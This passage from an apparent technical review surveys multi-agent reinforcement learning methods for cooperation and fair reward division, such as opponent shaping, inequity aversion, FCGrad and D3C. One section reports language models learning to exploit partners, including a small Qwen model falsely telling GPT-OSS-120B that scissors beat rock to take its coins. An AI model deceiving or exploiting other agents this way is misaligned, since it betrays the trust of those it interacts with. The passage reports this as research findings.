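| Harvest: half the agents have a wider beam | Wide-beam agents hit others more | Inequity aversion reduced conflict but widened the gap between the types | The two types behaved similarly |

In a version of Harvest where some agents earned three times as much per apple as others, inequity aversion made the division of rewards more unequal. The low-reward agents fell behind, and the method penalised being behind 60 times as heavily as being ahead. They stopped moving altogether, leaving the remaining apples to the high-reward agents. With social value orientation, both types fired equally often, but low-reward agents aimed at high-reward ones because removing those agents narrowed the gap.

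An apparent advantage can also harm the agent that has it. In the third row, when the special agent took its partner's coin, only coins of the special agent's own colour appeared. The selfish partner then collected most of those coins, and each one reduced the special agent's reward by 2.

Demir and colleagues tested the three corrections together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. In Coins, they also multiplied the inequity-aversion penalties by 4 to 13.5, so some of the improvement may have come from stronger penalties.

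The corrections are meant to produce cooperation, not equal returns. A low-reward agent at the top of its range still gets a third as much per apple as a high-reward agent. The range also reflects only what an agent has earned, so an agent that has always been exploited by its partner may have a low maximum and appear to be doing well.

### When one agent anticipates what the other will learn

In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses actions partly for their effect on what its partner learns next. This agent is a *shaper*, and a partner that doesn't do the same is a *naive learner*.

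An early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), calculates how the shaper's behaviour will affect its partner's next update, which requires knowing how the partner learns. A later method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), doesn't require this, because the shaper practises over many of the partner's updates and learns from its total reward across all of them. But Zhou and colleagues point out that this practice requires resetting the partner many times.

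In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to pairs of 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The models played five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its policy after each episode, while the shaper updated only after all five, using the total reward. The shaper's prompt also included a count of every outcome so far. It could therefore learn to accept a loss in an early episode if this changed its partner's behaviour in a later one.

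The naive learners used only their own rewards, and so did the shapers in all but one experiment. These results therefore show how a shaper can exploit a difference in foresight, but they don't show that reward sharing caused the exploitation.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
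| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. The shaper first cooperated just often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly stopped. By the end, its partner averaged 0.10 a round, although it could have guaranteed at least 1 by defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these rewards after training had ended, so the results don't show how long a partner that was still learning would have kept cooperating.

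In Chicken, an agent that refuses to swerve earns 3 if its partner swerves, and the partner earns 1. Two naive learners always settled into one of these unequal outcomes, but either agent could be the one earning 3. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and consistently earned 3.

Extra information alone did not produce this advantage. When one of two naive learners also received counts of the outcomes within an episode, it averaged 2.60 in Chicken and its partner 1.38, but the agents' starting behaviour decided who gained. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the labels for the partner's actions, making it less likely to swerve at first, the better-informed agent always ended up with 1 and its partner with 3.

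Shaping can also help both agents. In Stag Hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive learners ended at the lower-reward equilibrium, while pairs with a shaper consistently reached the higher-reward one. Both agents also gained in the last row of the table, where the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation was 6 instead of 3. This bonus explains why the shaper earned 5.88 and the other agent 2.86. If the bonus counts only as a learning reward, each agent's individual reward was about 3.

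Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both rewards. The table shows how this would differ from the bonus.

| Shaper's action | Partner's action | Shaper's individual reward | Reward with bonus | Sum of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

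Both schemes give the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation. But with the sum, the shaper gets 4 for cooperating with a defector and only 2 for defecting in response, so it has no reason to stop cooperating. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that at equilibrium the shaper then cooperates while its partner defects, the same one-sided outcome as in Escape Room. The bonus avoids this because cooperating with a defector still earns the shaper nothing.

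### Language models that learn to exploit others

A language model can learn to exploit a partner even without a shaping method. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on their own rewards with a multi-agent version of GRPO, and the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

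Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that did not learn during the game. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted these claims. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a similar result.

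Both OpenAI models date from 2025, and the opponent could practise against them while they stayed the same. The results show that a smaller model can exploit a larger one by training against it. Here too, the models that exploited others had learned only from their own rewards.

### Making help depend on past treatment

To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*. It replaces agent i's advantage at step t with

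A_i(t) + w_t A_j(t), where w_t = βγ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_i(k)

Here A_j is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. The quantity w_t works like a sharing weight that changes during the game. Training favours actions that help the partner when agent i has recently done better than expected (w_t is positive), and actions that hurt the partner when agent i has done worse (w_t is negative).

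Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for agent i and 3 for its partner. With w_t = 2, the combined advantage is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so agent i becomes more likely to take the action. With w_t = −2, it is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, so agent i becomes less likely to take it. The calculation requires the partner's rewards only during training.

The table gives average rewards in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs.

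| Partner of the Advantage Alignment model | Advantage Alignment model | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment model | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Model trained on its own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Model trained on the summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a selfish partner, the Advantage Alignment model earned 26.2, compared with 17.5 for a model trained on the summed reward. When paired with another Advantage Alignment model, it also earned far more than the 27.5 that selfish models earned together. New models trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate with it and couldn't exploit it.

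The Advantage Alignment models earned more than the models trained on the summed reward. Two of the eight training runs had produced greedy models, which could account for the gap. If those two did as well against summed-reward models as other selfish models had, both sides would have averaged about 43 in the remaining six pairs. The same calculation doesn't remove the gap in Split No-Comm, a game without messages in which agents divide several kinds of items. There, Advantage Alignment models averaged 134 against 102.7 for partners that always cooperated, and setting aside two greedy runs would still leave a gap of about 131 to 114.

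Zhou and colleagues use a similar idea in agents called *Reciprocators*, but put the condition into the reward. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus what it has done in return. At each step, it receives an extra reward equal to that balance multiplied by the effect of its action on its partner's expected return. So it earns extra reward for helping its partner when the balance is positive and for harming its partner when the balance is negative. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators can lead purely selfish learners to cooperate, without having access to how those learners update their policies.

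Advantage Alignment may be hard to transfer to other models. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings with Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three training runs broke down and the model produced malformed output. Their successful runs all used Qwen 2.5 models in two-player games.

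## Fairness terms and reward transfers

An agent can make its help depend on how its partner has treated it, but this only works if the partner can learn from how it is treated in return. A designer can also train the agents on an objective that falls when one of them gets too little reward, or transfer reward from one agent to another.

### Penalties for being behind and ahead

Inequity aversion started as an economic model of human behaviour. Hughes and colleagues adapted it to learning agents in 2018, with the learning reward

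u_i = r_i − α/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here e_i is a running sum of agent i's rewards in which older rewards fade. The formula compares these sums because agents rarely receive rewards at the same step. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they liken to guilt. Their strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these weights, if two agents have running sums of 10 and 4, the poorer one loses 30 and the richer one loses 0.3.

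The penalty for being ahead makes another apple worth less to an agent that has already eaten more than the others. The penalty applies as soon as the agent eats, long before the damage from a neglected river or a stripped patch appears. The penalty for being behind gives an agent a reason to fire its punishment beam at those who are ahead, which makes overeating less rewarding for them.

In five-agent Clean Up, the penalty for being ahead increased cooperation and the penalty for being behind did not. In Commons Harvest, the penalty for being ahead helped a little when all five agents had it. The penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one agent had it. Selfish agents did poorly in both games.

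Each penalty also has a weakness. The penalty for being ahead works only if enough agents have it, and an agent without it can benefit from the others' restraint. An agent can reduce its penalty for being behind by destroying richer agents' reward. With α = 5 and five agents, each point that a richer agent loses raises the poorer agent's learning reward by 1.25, although nobody receives the point.

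In a single round of Escape Room, inequity aversion discourages cooperation. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and falls 11 behind its partner, so its learning reward is −1 − 11α, compared with 0 for standing still. The penalty for being ahead can help if the running sums carry over to another round. Ignoring the fading, the door agent starts that round 11 ahead. If it pulls the lever for its partner, it loses 1, but both sums become 9 and it avoids a penalty of 11β. Pulling therefore gives it a higher learning reward if β is above 1/11, or about 0.09. This penalty can keep agents taking turns after one has pulled the lever, but it cannot prompt the first pull.

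The method also requires every agent to know the others' recent rewards at each step. Hughes and colleagues' agents earned more in total than selfish ones. In the later variant, agents shared the cleaning evenly but collected less in total than the most productive groups.

### Objectives between the sum and the lowest return

Instead of adding penalties to the rewards, a designer can train every agent to maximise a function of all the returns that favours even divisions. An *α-fair* objective adds up U_α(R_i) over the agents, where

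U_α(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x when α = 1

This α is unrelated to the penalty for being behind. At α = 0, the objective is the sum of the returns. At α = 1, it is the sum of their logarithms, which ranks outcomes by the geometric mean of the returns, as Nash welfare does. As α grows without limit, only the lowest return matters.

The table compares two possible divisions. The uneven one has the larger total.

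| α | Score for returns of 10 and 1 | Score for returns of 4 and 4 | Preferred division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8 | Uneven |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 8 | Uneven |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | Even |
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.5 | Even |

Choosing α means choosing how much total reward to give up for a more even division. One more point for an agent with return x adds about x^(−α) to the score. If two agents have returns of 10 and 1, a point for the poorer agent counts ten times as much as a point for the richer one at α = 1, and a hundred times as much at α = 2.

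Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a learning algorithm. Every agent learns from the same weighted sum of all the agents' advantages:

A_F = Σ_j A_j / (ν + V_j)^α

V_j is the return that agent j expects from the start of the episode, and ν is a constant that keeps the denominator positive. Suppose α = 1, ν is negligible and two agents expect returns of 100 and 10. An action that adds 5 to the first agent's return and takes 1 from the second's raises the plain sum by 4. Its fair advantage is 5/100 − 1/10 = −0.05, so the agents learn to avoid it.

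The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, each taking account of the changes made before its turn. A limit on the size of each update keeps the estimates reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that the fair objective never falls from one round of updates to the next, and that the policies the process approaches are Nash equilibria. But these are equilibria of a game in which every agent's payoff is the fair objective. An agent maximising only its own return might still gain by changing its policy, so the theorem doesn't show that self-interested owners would accept the result.

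Xu and colleagues tested two versions, built on the existing algorithms HATRPO and HAPPO, with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Commons Harvest, both versions collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the plain sum, and divided them more equally. In Clean Up, the division was again more equal, but the total barely increased. Higher values of α generally made the division more equal. An earlier algorithm from the same team, which has no such guarantees, matched the HATRPO version in Harvest and seemed better than both new versions in Clean Up.

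Pursuing fairness did not reduce total reward in these tests, but the evidence is limited. The ranges that Xu and colleagues plot show how much each curve fluctuated over time, not how much separate training runs differed. Training also became unstable when α was above 1. The poorest agent then dominates the objective, so if it explores badly, every agent gets an erratic learning signal.

The theory requires positive rewards and agents that can see the full state of the game. Escape Room violates the first condition because pulling the lever gives a reward of -1. Adding a constant to every return fixes this, but the constant affects how strongly the objective favours equality.

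### Adjusting conflicting gradients

An agent can also pursue its own return and the group's average return separately, and adjust its update when the two conflict. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) introduces a method for this called FCGrad. At each update, the agent calculates one gradient to raise its own return, g_ind, and another to raise the average return of all agents, g_col. If the gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted mixture of them. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the agent compares its own expected return with the group's average.

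An agent below the average follows its individual gradient, after removing the part that would lower the average:

g = g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / ‖g_col‖²) g_col

An agent above the average follows the collective gradient, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g_ind = (3, −1) and g_col = (0, 2). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. If the agent's return is below the average, it follows (3, 0), which raises its own return and leaves the average unchanged for a small enough step. If its return is above the average, it follows (0.6, 1.8), which raises the average and leaves its own return unchanged.

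Kim and Sycara prove that an agent's own small FCGrad updates lower neither its return nor the average. They conclude that all agents' returns improve when everyone uses FCGrad, but this doesn't follow. If a poorer agent raises its return while the average stays the same, the other agents' total return must fall by the same amount, so FCGrad can redistribute reward.

They also prove that each agent's return converges to the average, assuming conflicts recur for as long as a gap remains. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice.

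FCGrad was tested in Clean Up and Harvest with four agents, and in an unequal version of Coins where 15 of every 16 coins are green. The table gives the Gini index of individual returns, averaged over four training runs.

| Training method | Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
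| Fixed mixture of the two gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Harvest, two agents always started near the apples and two started farther away. When all four learned from the average return, the two nearby agents earned more than the others. With FCGrad, all four earned similar amounts, and the average return was higher than with any other method tested. Inequity aversion had a slightly lower Gini index, but its agents all collected few apples.

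In Clean Up, when agents learned from the average return, one mostly cleaned while another took most of the apples. With FCGrad, all four agents had reasonably similar returns, and the average was about the same. Most of the reduction in inequality came from including the individual gradient at all, since the fixed mixture had already lowered the Gini index from 0.558 to 0.266. Handling conflicts separately lowered it further to 0.223. In Harvest, handling conflicts separately accounted for more than half of the improvement.

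Equalising the agents' returns in the unequal Coins game sharply reduces their total. If each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent earns 1 from 16 coins. To equalise their returns, the red agent has to take some green coins. Each one gives the red agent 1 and reduces the green agent's return by 3, the 1 it would have earned plus the penalty of 2. After the red agent takes 3.5 green coins on average, each agent has 4.5, so the total falls from 16 to 9. These figures are calculated from the payoffs, assuming the agents collect every coin.

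FCGrad needs every agent's rewards during training but not the other agents' policies. Its convergence result assumes that every agent uses it, but nothing in the method stops an agent with higher rewards from ignoring the average and following its own gradient.

### Paying the agent at the lever

A payment can make even a single round of Escape Room equal. If the door agent pays t to the lever agent for pulling, their returns are

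lever agent: −1 + t, door agent: 10 − t

The agent that pulls gains when t is above 1, and the door agent still gains as long as t is below 10. Their returns are equal at t = 5.5, when each gets 4.5. The total is 9 for any t, so the transfer doesn't reduce it.

A transfer of 1.1 is enough to get the lever agent to pull, but leaves it with 0.1 and its partner with 8.9. The transfer that restores effort can therefore be much smaller than the one that divides the gains evenly. Some rule also has to enforce the deal, because a lever agent that receives the transfer in advance could keep it without pulling, and a door agent that promises to make it afterwards has no immediate reason to do so.

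Whether the lever agent keeps the payment matters even more. If the designer makes the transfer only in the training signal, both agents may learn from a reward of 4.5 each, but the environment still gives the lever agent −1 and the other agent 10. The lever agent then behaves as if it had been paid, although it hasn't been. The payment changes the actual outcome only if it goes into an account that the agent or its owner can use.

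LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which Yang and colleagues introduced with Escape Room, lets agents learn to reward one another. Each agent has an additional network that takes the others' actions as input and sets how much reward to give them. Training adjusts this network to raise the giver's own reward from the environment, accounting for how the rewards it gives will change what the recipients learn. The door agent can thus learn to reward its partner for pulling the lever. A penalty on giving discourages unnecessarily large rewards.

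This penalty doesn't make the giver fund what it hands out. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) point out in *D3C* that LIO and some similar methods let agents create the extra reward without explaining where it comes from. If the payments stood for money, someone outside the team might have to supply it. LIO also requires each agent to have access to the others' policies, payment rules and returns.

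Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* that a recipient can't turn down an LIO payment. This could matter when the two agents' aims conflict, since the giver chooses payments that benefit itself. In the paper's small Clean Up game, LIO produced one cleaner and one apple picker when there were two agents, but no clear division of the cleaning emerged with three.

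### How much reward agents need to exchange

Agents can also agree in advance to exchange a fixed share of all their rewards, so they don't have to decide how much to transfer for each action. In Willis and colleagues' scheme, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and the others split the rest. The *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate.

Suppose n agents can contribute to a fund that multiplies each contribution by k and divides the result equally. A contribution of 1 lowers the agent's payoff after the exchange by s, and the fund returns k/n to each agent. After receiving its portion of everyone's gains, the contributor has a net change of

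−s + s(k/n) + (1 − s)(k/n) = k/n − s

An agent contributes when s, the share of its reward that it keeps, is below k/n, where k is the multiplier on contributions and n is the number of agents. With five agents and a multiplier of 3, each agent contributes if it keeps less than 60% of its reward. If contributions above some level are multiplied by only 2, agents contribute everything only if they keep less than 40%.

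Willis and colleagues could not calculate s* this way for larger games, so they estimated it by training. They first trained seven agents without any exchange, so that selfish behaviour could develop, then lowered s in steps. They ran this five times and took the largest s whose final total was not statistically worse than the best total. The table gives the average totals near the threshold, with the equivalent sharing weight w on each teammate's reward.

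| Share kept, s | Sharing weight, w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate that s* is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, so agents had to give away around 70% of what they earned before cooperation reliably replaced selfish behaviour. Giving away more did not raise the total reward. In separate runs that started without established selfish behaviour, agents at s* did better than agents that shared everything equally, and agents that kept slightly more than s* also learned to cooperate, though more slowly.

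Exchange improved the total in both games but did not produce the best possible outcome. In Harvest, one agent playing alone collected more than the seven did together. Willis and colleagues note that under equal sharing, all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stayed in a corner.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows that poor cooperation doesn't always come from conflicting incentives. Some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while others reward everyone. Exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Willis and colleagues found that eating the shared kind was better even for a selfish agent, because it made more of them grow for others to eat later. Agents often failed to learn this because the benefit came much later, so they needed better training rather than a new division of reward.

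In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner after the exchange began and ate no apples. Its final reward depends entirely on whether the exchange is real or exists only during training. Suppose such a cleaner works with six equally successful apple pickers, who collect 4,613 apples in total, and each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. If the exchange is real, the cleaner ends up with about 577 and each picker with about 673. If it exists only during training, the cleaner ends up with 0 and each picker with about 769.

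A real exchange of rewards requires reliable information about what each agent earns, because an agent that keeps a quarter of each apple it reports could keep all of any apple it hid. An agent might also prefer not to join the exchange. In the public-goods game, it would benefit if only the others exchanged rewards, since it could contribute nothing and still receive its part of the fund.

### Trading shares by consent

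Kölle and colleagues tested whether agents would choose to share rewards. Their agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. If an agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and receives a fraction 1 − s of its partner's, cooperation is its best reply to either action when s is below two thirds.

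| Rule for sharing | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| No sharing | Both defected |
| Compulsory equal division | Both cooperated |
| Each step, rewards are divided if both agents choose to share | Both defected |
| Agents can swap shares of their future rewards, 50% at a time | Both cooperated |
| Agents can swap shares of their future rewards, 10% at a time | Both cooperated |

The option to share wasn't enough in the third case because an agent could defect and stop sharing in the same step. It then got 0 instead of the −1 it would have got by sharing and cooperating. In the last two cases, both agents had to consent to a swap or its reversal, so an agent that had traded away half of its reward could not take it back just before defecting. This is probably why these rules succeeded, although the agents took a long time to learn and at first drifted towards defection. With 10% trades,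 they ended up keeping about 40% of their own rewards and receiving about 60% of their partner's, which is more sharing than the calculation requires.

Kölle and colleagues also tested a two-agent Clean Up game on a 7-by-7 grid. Before each episode, each agent proposed what percentage of its own reward to keep, and the larger proposal applied to both. Either agent could therefore prevent sharing by proposing 100%. The agents still learned to divide the work between a cleaner and an apple picker. Their combined reward reached only about 11, and the researchers aren't sure that this level was stable.

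Consent protects agents from unwanted exchanges, but it also lets an agent with a valuable position keep its advantage. In Escape Room with fixed roles, swapping half of each agent's reward takes 5.5 from the door agent. It would keep more by swapping just over a tenth, which is enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile for the other agent. Kölle and colleagues value all shares equally and leave setting prices to future work. They see no clear way for agents to misuse the market, but they didn't train an agent to try.

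### Learning how much to share

In D3C, agents learn how to divide their rewards while they learn to play. Each agent decides what fraction of its reward to keep and what fraction to give to each of the others. These fractions add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same. If the door agent in Escape Room passes on 20% of its reward and the lever agent keeps everything, their learning rewards are 8 and 1.

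Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward, then tries a slightly different division for a random number of training steps. If its return falls, it moves its division in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the *price of anarchy*, which compares a game's worst equilibrium with the best total the group could achieve.

One example in the D3C paper is a road network with four drivers. Without a shortcut, each trip takes 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens, every driver gains by taking it, whatever the others do, so all four take it and each trip lengthens to 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/65, or about 1.23. Drivers trained with D3C came close to the 65-minute outcome because each had learned to count some of the delay it caused others.

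In five-agent Clean Up, agents that maximised the total reward always split into two cleaners and three apple eaters. D3C agents took turns at both jobs, and all of them earned something. They did better than selfish agents, individually and as a group. Gemp and colleagues treat the total reward of the agents that maximised it as the best possible, so turn-taking could at most match it. They trained D3C ten times but show individual returns for only three randomly chosen runs, which makes it hard to tell how consistently the agents took turns.

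The agents' willingness to share could also change during training. In Coins, they first learned to cooperate, then became more selfish and took more of each other's coins, and later returned to cooperating. This happened with several settings.

D3C needs each agent to broadcast its rewards, but not its policy. An agent can keep all of its own reward and still receive whatever the others pass to it. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee everything a designer might want, citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. It rules out a mechanism that always achieves the best total, balances its budget, attracts voluntary participants and makes the intended behaviour an equilibrium, all at once. Of these four properties, D3C guarantees only the balanced budget.

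In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) let agents adjust their own credo weights in Clean Up, again with six agents in three teams of two. The agents started with full sharing, and every 96 episodes a second learning algorithm inside each agent changed that agent's weights. These agents earned 34.2% more than agents that kept full sharing throughout. Agents that always shared only within their teams earned slightly more than the adjusting agents, but divided the reward less equally.

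When Tilbury and Radke trained new agents with the learned weights fixed from the start, those agents earned slightly more than the team-sharing agents and remained more equal. But Tilbury and Radke don't specify whether their equality score uses individual rewards or learning rewards, and sharing makes learning rewards more equal by definition.

The rule for dividing the pool also favours agents that earn little. Each agent chooses what fraction of its reward to contribute and receives a share of the pool proportional to that fraction, not to the amount it put in. Suppose one agent earns nothing and contributes 100%, while another earns 10 and contributes 20%. The pool contains 2, and the agent that earned nothing gets 1.67. This can support a cleaner, but it rewards an idle agent equally. It also gives the higher earner a reason to contribute less.
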